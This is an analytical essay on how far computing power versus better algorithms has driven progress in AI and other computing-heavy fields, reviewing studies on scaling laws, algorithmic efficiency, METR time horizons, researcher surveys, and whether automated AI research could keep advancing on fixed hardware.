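Thompson and colleagues found that computing power statistically explains 49% to 94% of the improvement, but this does not mean that the rest would have disappeared without better software. Programs improved while computers got faster, so some of the improvement attributed to computing power came from software. They accept part of this point, since they count the algorithm changes needed to use more computing power as part of its contribution.

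The stricter check sharply reduces most of the figures. In chess, the gain from ten times the computing power falls from 242 points to 93, and computing power accounts for almost none of the variation. This check may be too harsh, because programmers often need years to make full use of a new machine. The true contribution is probably between the two results, but the data don't allow a precise estimate.

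There is little data to show that protein folding is an exception. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers but found usable computing figures for only five programs, so the stricter check rests on four comparisons. A separate experiment is more informative because it gave more computing power to a single program, Rosetta. On the hardest proteins, the regression shows a gain of 0.3 points out of 100 for each tenfold increase in computing power, although the paper's text gives 3%. Both figures are well below the 6.7 points from the comparison between programs, so most of the difference between the five programs must have come from better methods, or from methods that made better use of the extra computation.

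The oil figures come only from BP. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies, but they dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data and Chevron because its records looked unreliable. Before analyzing BP's results, they removed the long-term trend, since drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites.

Satellites and other weather instruments improved along with the computers, so better observations probably produced some of the gain in forecasting that the straight line attributes to computing power. Thompson and colleagues rely on tests by engineers to show that more computation improves results. For example, before buying a faster machine, the American weather agency can run a forecasting program for two hours instead of the usual one and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they do not show how much of past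 progress it produced.

Oil companies also had to wait for faster computers before they could use a known method. Geologists map rock by sending waves through the ground and calculating how they bounce back. In the late 1970s, computers were too slow to solve the full equations in three dimensions, so companies worked with two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional models became possible in 1982. About 70% of wells succeed with them, compared with 30% to 35% without.

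Thompson and colleagues stress that steady gains took exponentially growing computing power in all five fields. This pattern depends partly on how performance is measured. Elo ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Ten times the computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies a program's odds of winning by about four. Measured by those odds, the diminishing returns look much less severe.

Weather forecasters would like models that divide the air into blocks one kilometre wide, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing power. If the trend in the table holds, this would reduce the error of a three-day forecast by about 1.1°F. If price-performance stopped improving, forecasters would have to pay about 2,000 times as much for computing, unless programmers found a cheaper way to do the calculation.

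### The hardware lottery

So far the argument has treated computing power as a single quantity, but chips do some calculations much more efficiently than others. Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can succeed over a better one because it suits the available hardware and software.

Neural networks are her main example of an idea that hardware held back for a long time. Most of the parts existed by 1989, including backpropagation, which researchers had invented more than once since the 1960s. But ordinary processors were badly suited to the work. A neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications that a machine can do at the same time. Ordinary processors handle complicated sequences of instructions well, but they must keep fetching data from memory through a narrow channel.

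Designers built graphics cards for games and films, but the cards do that kind of work well because drawing a picture also consists of many small, independent calculations. According to Hooker, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

Neural networks were also awkward to write in LISP and Prolog, the languages most AI researchers used until the mid-1990s. These languages suited programs built from logical rules, and Hooker thinks they partly explain why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long. Companies tried to build special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but they had too few customers to pay for new versions.

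An algorithm can also be too small to make good use of powerful hardware. In his rerun, Karpathy tried LeCun's network on an A100, a powerful AI chip, and it trained more slowly than on his laptop. The network was tiny and processed one image at a time, so most of the chip went unused.

Hooker worries that today's hardware hides other good ideas. Her example is capsule networks, which are meant to recognise objects from different angles and keep track of how the parts fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on the chips that AI companies use. Capsule networks may simply be a worse idea that would have failed on better-suited chips too. Hooker admits that such questions are hard to answer because nobody can replay history with different hardware.

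If Hooker is right, some of the ideas people think are missing may already have been published but look unpromising because they run slowly on existing chips. Researchers could then make progress by using chips better suited to them, even if the underlying technology stopped improving.

A slowdown in general-purpose chips would also change what chip makers build. For decades, specialised chips made little sense because ordinary processors soon overtook them. If ordinary processors improve more slowly, specialised chips stay ahead for longer. But in 2020, developing a new chip typically took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million, so companies prefer to design chips for methods that already have many users. Stagnation could therefore bring further gains for today's neural networks while making it harder for unusual methods to compete.

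### The cost of running a finished system

A correct algorithm can still be useless if it is too expensive or slow to run. By one estimate, even the earliest computer weather models would have taken 204,800 people to work out by hand before the weather arrived.

For language models, the price of a given level of performance has been falling very quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared what it cost to run three sets of test questions between April 2024 and late 2025. One set covered advanced science, one competition mathematics and one programming. They fitted an equation of this form:

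log(price of running the test) = a + b × score + c × time

The score in this equation is on a stretched scale, because a model cannot get more than 100%. c measures how much the price changes each year for models with the same score. Gundlach and colleagues used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. On the science and mathematics tests, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

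Gundlach and colleagues then tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms. They looked at open-weight models, whose trained connection strengths are public. Anyone with suitable chips can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The researchers divided the fall in these prices by the fall in hardware prices and were left with a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

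These estimates have wide margins of error. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, the price falls were almost half as large. Prices fell 1.7-fold a year at the lowest science scores and 31-fold at the highest. The programming test had only 21 price records, too few to rule out no progress. A company can also train a small model to do well on familiar kinds of test questions, which makes it look like a cheap replacement for a large model even if it is worse at other work.

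The total price of running the tests rose for the science questions and stayed about level for the programming tasks, where some models cost thousands of dollars to test. Newer models were larger and wrote out longer chains of reasoning before answering, which used up the savings.

The system imagined earlier uses $10,000 of compute to do an hour's worth of professional work. If prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, that cost would drop to $100 in two to three years. If hardware prices froze and only better methods reduced the cost, by a factor of three a year, it would take a little over four years. The freeze would therefore delay affordable human-level AI by a year or two, provided that methods kept improving at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured while chips were still getting cheaper.

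## Whether algorithms keep improving without more computation

Better methods could improve AI a great deal after hardware stalled, if researchers kept finding them. The earlier estimate that effective compute would grow 243-fold in five years with no extra hardware assumes that methods would keep improving at the recent rate. But every measurement of that rate comes from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the apparent progress in methods may be an effect of the extra compute.

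### Progress as a residual

Researchers cannot observe the quality of methods directly, so they usually infer it, much as economists infer technological progress from growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. They use a scaling law to predict how much a model should improve with more compute alone, and credit any further improvement to better methods. Suppose a new model used ten times as much compute as an old one but, according to the scaling law, the old design would have needed 1,000 times its original compute to do equally well. Researchers would credit better methods with the remaining factor of 100.

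Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied this approach to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation measured how well a model predicted the next token in one of three standard text collections. Their equation had this form:

error = a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of connections in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. They then let connections and data each count for a fixed percentage more every year, as if newer models were larger and trained on more text than they really were. The percentages that best fitted the results gave the rate of progress.

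By this estimate, the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Projected from 2014 to 2023, that rate makes better methods equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold, roughly three-fifths of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Both totals fit a span of ten years better than nine. In a separate calculation that compared pairs of models, larger models and more data accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better methods for 5% to 40%.

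The 22,000-fold gain is a projection, and the data show no gain close to that size. Over ten years, the confidence interval implies a gain of anywhere from about 340-fold to 100-million-fold.

The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Ho and colleagues warned is probably untrue. They tried other versions of the equation in which the exponents α and β changed over time, so that newer models gained more from each increase in size. These versions predicted held-out results almost as well as the main one, so the data provide little evidence about whether progress is the same at every scale or depends on scale.

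Newer models usually had both better methods and more compute. To separate their effects, researchers would need old designs trained with enormous amounts of compute and new designs trained with very little, but few people have had a reason to train either.

### Old parts in a new model

Experiments can avoid this problem because the researcher chooses each model's methods and amount of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain.

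The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They started with a small modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 3.6 million connections. They then swapped in one older part at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

Most of the changes made little difference to the amount of computation needed. Rescaling the network's signals before each layer rather than after it helped most, reducing computation by a factor of 1.87. A newer procedure for adjusting the connections reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of marking word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Changing how fast the network learns at each stage of training reduced it by less than 5%.

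The savings also overlapped. Moving from the best design of the early 2010s to the modern transformer reduced the computation needed 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the individual gains would give 21.7-fold. The likely reason is that designers choose parts to suit one another. An old part may work worse in a modern network than in its original one, so replacing parts one at a time makes each modern part look more valuable than it was. Multiplying the gains from separate papers will therefore probably overestimate total progress.

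Gundlach and colleagues then included other researchers' estimates for improvements they could not test. These estimates were twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their connections for each token, threefold for better training data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The combined gain was about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of the gain they were trying to account for.

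### Gains that grow with compute

Comparing designs at different scales revealed most of the missing gain. Before 2017, the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. A transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones.

The researchers trained both designs at many sizes, up to about 20 million connections for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. They fitted these equations to the best results at each level of compute, using an early form of the transformer:

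LSTM: error above the floor = 39.7 / C^0.067

Early transformer: error above the floor = 74.9 / C^0.089

C is the training compute in FLOP. The floor is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Ten times the compute cuts the LSTM's error above the floor by about 14% and the transformer's by about 19%, and this difference compounds with each further tenfold increase. The table uses the two equations to calculate how much compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer.

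| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Error above the floor | Compute for an equally good LSTM (FLOP) | Gain from the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14-fold |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.53 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130-fold |
| 10²² | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300-fold |

The two designs are the same in every row, so the gain rises about ninetyfold from the top row to the bottom only because developers use more compute. If compute had stopped growing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain would have stayed at 130-fold.

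The other change that depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. OpenAI's 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" advised putting most of any increase into size. With ten times the compute, this meant making the model 5.4 times larger and using 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. This is known as the Chinchilla rule, after a model they trained.

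OpenAI's advice was wrong partly because it came from experiments on small models. It was nearly right at that scale, but following it wastes more computation as developers move further from that scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the Chinchilla rule reduces the computation needed 3.7-fold compared with OpenAI's advice at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023.

Nobody knows how closely developers followed either rule. By the formula used in this calculation, GPT-3 would have had about 500 billion connections if OpenAI had followed its own advice, but OpenAI built it with 175 billion. The real saving may therefore have been smaller than calculated.

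At 2023 compute, the reconstructed gain is made up as follows:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360, allowing for rounding

The table's last row is close to the product of the first two numbers because its equations assume that developers divide compute well. The two changes behind those numbers account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

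This total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's projection. Better data and many small improvements could explain the gap, or the projection could be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for the link between compute and methods might lower the projection about tenfold.

If they are right, a single rate of algorithmic progress means little without a point of comparison. If developers kept training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute every year, their methods would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but would stay twice as good as ordinary transformers, with no improvement at all. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better methods, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would have provided in that time.

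### How far the extrapolation reaches

The experiments were very small. Assuming six operations per connection for each token, training the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Applying the results to 2023 models requires extending the curves by a factor of about 65,000.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated total over that distance. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two changes that depend on scale still account for most of the gain throughout that range, so this conclusion is more reliable than the 3,360-fold total.

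The comparison may also have been unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers while few studied how to enlarge LSTMs. Better settings might make LSTMs improve faster with scale and shrink the transformer's advantage. Similarly, researchers long believed that transformers trained much worse with the older procedure for adjusting connections than with the newer one, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

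The reconstruction also stops in 2023 and leaves out most later work, including reinforcement learning and training models to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the initial training compute, although such models cost more to run. These newer methods may depend either more or less on scale than the older ones did.

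### Experiments with frozen compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues asked whether language models could keep improving if compute stopped growing. They divided methods into those that help at any scale, which they called compute-independent, and those that help mainly at large scale. They trained small copies of GPT-2 at two sizes and measured how much compute each method saved. A figure below 1 means the method wasted compute.

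| Method | Gain with about 50 million connections | Gain with about 110 million connections |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Layer normalisation keeps the network's signals within a stable range, and rotary encoding marks the order of the tokens. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention shares part of the comparison between several attention heads, mainly to save memory when the finished model runs.

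Sanderson and colleagues classify the methods in the first three rows as compute-independent and conclude that progress could continue with frozen compute. Their results support this only weakly. The combined gain was about 3.5-fold on the smaller model but 1.8-fold on one roughly twice as large. If that decline continued, the gain would disappear long before models reached modern size. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers stopped each run after 50,000 steps, while fully training the larger model would take about 600,000.

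Developers already use all three methods, or similar ones, so they cannot get the same gain from them again after a halt. They would need new methods that are equally effective. The experiment shows that some methods help without more compute, but not how many such methods remain undiscovered.

The bottom two rows suggest that small experiments can mislead researchers. Sparse attention nearly doubled the compute the smaller model needed but did almost no harm to the larger one. A researcher who could test only the smaller model might reasonably have abandoned the technique.

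### Discovering a method and benefiting from it

A method can take little compute to discover but a great deal of compute before it is useful. To measure the compute needed for discovery, Barnett listed 36 methods that developers used in the initial training of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each method's original paper.

The experiments behind the transformer took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them all in about 28 hours. The scaling equations suggest that the transformer gave a more than thousandfold gain to developers who could use 10²² FLOP to train a model. Developers with very little compute might still have invented it, but they would have gained much less from it.

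A quarter of the methods took almost no computation to develop. They do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model. Some still required many chips because they were meant to make large clusters work together.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 methods people could have developed under a strict limit on compute. About half would have been possible if each project could use no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half if each group could use no more than eight H100s. These counts give every method equal weight. If a few methods provide most of the progress, as the experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest, the effect of a limit would depend heavily on which methods it blocked.

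Discovering new methods also takes more and more compute. Among methods that took a significant amount of calculation, the compute used rose 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware speed rose 2.1-fold. If compute use kept rising at that rate and a company's experimental compute stayed flat, after five years it could run only about a hundredth as many such projects. But researchers may have used more compute partly because they had it. People with less would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones earlier.

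Published experiments also account for only part of the computation used to develop a method. Papers rarely report the ideas that failed, and companies often test a method again at a much larger scale before they trust it. OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments suggests that the unreported part is large, so Barnett's caps would probably have kept more than half of the methods out of the models that used them.

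A worldwide halt would be much less restrictive than these caps. Developers would keep the machines they have and could still test ideas at the size of today's largest models. A new method that works best at large scale would immediately give them its full benefit at that scale. For example, if compute had been stuck at 10²² FLOP when the transformer was invented, developers would still have gained about 1,300-fold over LSTMs. They would only have missed the further gains from larger runs.

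### Why methods favour large scale

The halt could do more damage if good methods eventually run out of compute to exploit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe this possibility in an appendix to their September paper. The usual model equates capability with effective compute, A × C. They compare it with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, C) × C

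Here min(A, C) is the smaller of A and C. Better methods help only until A reaches C, after which further improvements have no effect unless developers get more compute. The table shows what happens if compute stays at 100 arbitrary units.

| Quality of methods (A) | Capability under the usual model | Capability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
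| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Under the alternative model, if compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too, however much the methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues think that Gundlach's results rule out the usual model. The experiments give good evidence that some gains depend on scale, but they cannot show that progress would stop entirely without more compute, and the paper presents the alternative only as an extreme case.

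The appendix also gives a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for methods that worked best at a fixed scale. If compute stopped growing, their incentives would change, and they might find methods that get more from the same hardware. Economists call such a shift directed technical change. University groups with few chips already do some of this work.

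The history of neural networks only partly fits this explanation. Researchers developed backpropagation decades before anyone had the large computers it suits, so they sometimes find methods that work well at large scale without looking for them. But they returned to neural networks once graphics cards made them practical, as the explanation would predict.

Even if researchers changed direction, they might not find much, because more efficient methods may not exist, however strong the incentives to find them. The brain is some evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show how long people would take to discover how to achieve it.

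### DeepSeek-V3 and scarce chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American export controls, is an imperfect test of what researchers do when chips are scarce. Its chief executive has said that the ban on advanced chip shipments was a bigger problem for the company than money.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours on the H800, a weaker version of the H100. According to Sanderson and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B performed about as well or worse, but took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, about eleven times as many.

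The comparison does not isolate the effect of better methods. Chip-hours measure how long chips ran, not how many operations they performed, and DeepSeek saved time partly by doing some calculations with fewer bits. A company with plenty of chips might also have been able to build a more efficient model than Meta's. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the total excludes experiments done before the final training.

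DeepSeek also benefited from research by others. Barnett traced 17 methods in DeepSeek-V3 and found that five came from DeepSeek itself. He thinks this share may be overstated, because companies tend to cite their own work. Most of the other methods came from people outside the company, some of whom had much more compute. If compute stopped growing worldwide, nobody could borrow discoveries from a group whose compute was still growing.

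DeepSeek's computation was scarce only compared with that of its richest competitors. At 20% of the H100's peak speed, 2.79 million chip-hours amount to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six or seven times the computation used to train GPT-3.

DeepSeek's case is still useful evidence about incentives. Its engineers concentrated on saving memory and computation, as the theory of directed technical change predicts. Their models came close to the best of the time, which suggests that a company can make up for a good deal of a chip shortage with better methods. The case does not show how long such savings could continue if chips never improved.

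### Newer estimates

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, partly because some cover only initial training while others also cover post-training. The table converts each yearly rate into the gain it would produce over five years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Initial training | 1.5-fold | 8-fold |
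| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | Initial training | 2.1- to 2.5-fold | 41- to 98-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training | About 3-fold | 243-fold |
| Whitfill and others, 2025 | All stages | 3.5-fold | 525-fold |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | All stages | 10-fold | 100,000-fold |

Cunningham and colleagues collected most of these figures. The 2.1-fold rate comes from the revised version of Gundlach's paper. Some estimates are higher still. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold to 60-fold a year. The top rate is hard to believe as a lasting trend, because methods would improve almost 800-million-fold in five years.

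Estimates for recent models are especially uncertain because companies have published little about training compute since 2024. Researchers must often guess how much compute a model used before they can calculate how much its methods saved. The broader estimates also depend on which tests researchers use, since companies can train models to do well on particular tests.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, and attribute the fall to better methods. This figure is more relevant to a hardware halt because its target is fixed and fairly modest. It may be too high if it includes some of the gains from faster chips. If it is roughly right, methods have kept improving for small models too, and at a much faster rate than Gundlach's small-scale estimate. Better training data, which that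 estimate leaves out, could account for part of the difference. But the researchers had more compute for their experiments every year, so even this figure does not show how much they would have achieved without that growth.

The time needed depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. In the earlier example, better methods alone took almost five years to produce a 200-fold gain at threefold a year. At tenfold a year they would take a little over two years, and at 1.5-fold, 13 years.

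## How much a compute slowdown would delay AI, and whether automated research could make up for it

The waiting times calculated so far, such as two to 13 years for a 200-fold gain, assume that the growth of compute doesn't affect how quickly methods improve. If slower growth in compute also slows the search for better methods, the wait will be longer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay using a model that includes this effect. Other researchers think that AI systems could take over the research and keep methods improving quickly on existing chips.

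### A model of compute and task length

Whitfill and colleagues measure AI by its time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the leading models' time horizon doubled about every seven months. The metric covers only software work, so even a one-year horizon would not by itself amount to human-level AI.

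The model has two equations. In the first, the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, the A × C used earlier:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The second equation, which economists use to describe how research produces growth, covers the improvement of methods:

improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is experimental compute. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth in methods, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Each improvement in methods raises the bottom of that fraction, so developers need more and more experimental compute to keep up the same percentage growth. Progress settles at the rate where top and bottom rise equally fast:

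growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

The horizon grows with both parts of effective compute. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If developers expand training and experiments together, C and E grow as fast as total research compute, and the equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ / β) × growth of compute

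Because compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates until 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ stayed constant over those years. If it remains constant, the horizon's growth rate will change in proportion to the growth rate of compute. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same methods would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

### The length of the delay

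These equations measure growth on a logarithmic scale, so halving it reduces fivefold yearly growth in compute to about 2.2-fold and lengthens the horizon's doubling time from seven months to 14. The table shows how long it would take to reach longer horizons, starting from one hour.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Months at the old pace | Months with compute growth halved |
|---|---|---|---|
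| 8 hours (a working day) | 3.0 | 21 | 42 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 5.3 | 37 | 75 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 7.4 | 52 | 103 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 11.0 | 77 | 154 |

A compute slowdown would delay harder AI milestones more, so one that hardly affects next year's models could delay much more capable ones by years.

The model also gives a rough estimate of the delay if only chip improvement stopped. At OpenAI, research compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If developers double their spending every year and chip price-performance keeps improving by the recent average of 49% a year, compute triples annually and the horizon doubles about every 7.6 months. If spending still doubles but price-performance is flat, compute and the horizon both double once a year. The horizon then takes 89 months instead of 56 to grow from one hour to one month, a delay of almost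 three years.

If compute stopped growing, the horizon would eventually stop growing too, though not at once. If methods were tripling every year when compute stopped growing, and λ and β were both 1, the second equation implies that methods would then improve by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. A would rise 6.5-fold in five years. If λ and β were both one half, it would rise 14-fold. Both gains are far below the 243-fold rise that steady tripling would give.

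These results leave out growth in the number of researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the second equation and give them about two-thirds of the weight, based on an earlier estimate for OpenAI. If staff grows 60% a year, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Staff may have grown faster, since Cunningham and colleagues assume it triples each year at the leading companies. With that rate and compute growing fivefold a year, the same formula gives a slowdown of about 38% when compute growth is halved.

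Hiring would also soften the effect of a complete halt in compute growth. If staff kept growing 60% a year, the rate of improvement in methods would settle at about 35% a year, and the horizon would double roughly every five years. But investors pay for both staff and chips, so whatever stopped compute growth might also stop the hiring.

### Testing the first equation

If the model is right, a plot of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line for any group of AI models built with the same methods, and the slope should be the same for different methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained in much the same way. They estimated the Qwen models' horizons from scores on standard tests and ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

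The researchers fitted a single slope to all 30 data points and allowed each combination of model family and test its own starting level. Compute accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² of 0.906). The points levelled off at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model short of data. When they corrected for this with the Chinchilla formula, R² rose to 0.949. A curve that bends downwards fitted slightly better still, with an R² of 0.972.

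This is reasonable evidence for the first equation, but it comes from only two model families. It does not test the second equation, in which experimental compute drives improvements in methods. Compute, staff and funding all grew steadily over the period, so the overall trends cannot show which produced the better methods.

The size of the delay depends a good deal on whether methods would also improve more slowly if compute grew more slowly, which is untested. The researchers estimate that methods improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of twofold to 37-fold. If methods kept improving 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, halving compute's exponential growth rate, from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year, would slow the horizon's growth by only 28%.

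### The forecast and what has happened since

To get dates from the model, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 and used the company's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information had reported. On those projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030.

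Under this scenario, AI first completes one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. It reaches 80% success on those tasks seven years later than it would have under the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that success rate later, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years.

The delays are longer if returns to compute diminish. AI is then projected to reach 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late, compared with two years late under a straight-line trend.

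Whitfill and colleagues forecast the effect of a slowdown in spending, assuming that the computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. If that growth also stalled, the delays would be longer.

METR has since found much faster growth than the seven-month trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR later lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but that is only about a third of a doubling.

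At 89 days per doubling, the horizon grows about 17-fold a year. If it still grew at the same rate as OpenAI's research compute, that compute would also have to grow that fast. But OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year and chips have been improving by 49% a year, which together give only about 4.5-fold annual growth.

Something other than the amount of compute must therefore have sped up progress on these tasks. New training methods are a likely cause, especially reinforcement learning and training models to reason at length, because developers widely adopted both in this period and both help with programming.

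The horizon's growth rate could still be proportional to that of compute, but with a faster starting pace. Halving the growth of compute would then lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 89 days to 178, and would delay the step from one-hour to one-month tasks by less than two years instead of more than four. But if the relation between compute and the horizon can change this much in two years, a forecast for 2033 deserves little confidence.

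The predicted slowdown remains untested because OpenAI's projections put its start at about 2028. The forecast may also be difficult to check, because METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### What AI researchers think hardware contributed

Another way to estimate the effect of a slowdown is to ask researchers what would have happened if past progress in hardware had been slower. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put this question to people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, a 17% response rate, and each respondent answered only some of the questions.

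| Imagined change | Median estimate of lost AI progress |
|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |

The imagined changes are not equally large, so the apparent ranking, with hardware mattering most and researchers least, may be misleading. Researcher effort is cut by a factor of two, while computing is four times as expensive by the end. The change to algorithms differs in another way, because it halves the results of research rather than the work that goes into it.

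The answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. If hardware, algorithms and data each added a separate share of progress, the losses from halving them one at a time would add up to at most 50%, but the three medians add up to 160%. Respondents may have thought that a shortage of one would waste the others. But even if AI could improve only as fast as hardware got cheaper, the hardware change would have reduced progress by a little under half, not 60%.

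Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the questions in a larger survey in late 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Hardware again had the largest estimated effect, and algorithms and researcher effort had the smallest. The answers were spread fairly evenly across the five inputs, which the researchers took as evidence against the common belief that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. Surprisingly many answers were 0% or 100%, and the researchers suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the questions. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) kept the warning about misunderstanding but left out the remark about the even spread.

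The surveys are therefore weak evidence that slower hardware progress would have slowed AI progress a lot, and they can't be used to estimate exactly how much. Their questions are also about a decade in which people did nearly all of the research.

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the 1,580 respondents in the analysis gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In the previous survey, the date was 2047. The organisers thought the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because their researchers now publish less at the conferences where the survey recruits.

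### AI researchers on fixed hardware

Whitfill and colleagues assume that there will be no feedback loop from AI systems doing AI research. If AI systems could do this research, developers could run millions of them, and each improvement in methods would make the next generation better at finding more. Tom Davidson discusses whether this loop could speed up without new hardware in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He defines a software intelligence explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in under a year with no additional hardware, and he puts the chance of one at 10% to 40%.

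Davidson thinks the best objection is that experiments need compute. Extra AI researchers could plan experiments better and waste less, but eventually they would be waiting for chips. As ideas got harder to find, each discovery would take more tests, so progress on fixed hardware would slow down again.

Economists describe this kind of limit with a constant-elasticity production function:

research speed = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

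K is compute, L is the amount of thinking that people and AI systems do, and w is the weight of compute. ρ measures how easily compute and thinking can replace each other. If ρ is negative, research requires both, and a fixed amount of compute limits research speed however much thinking is added.

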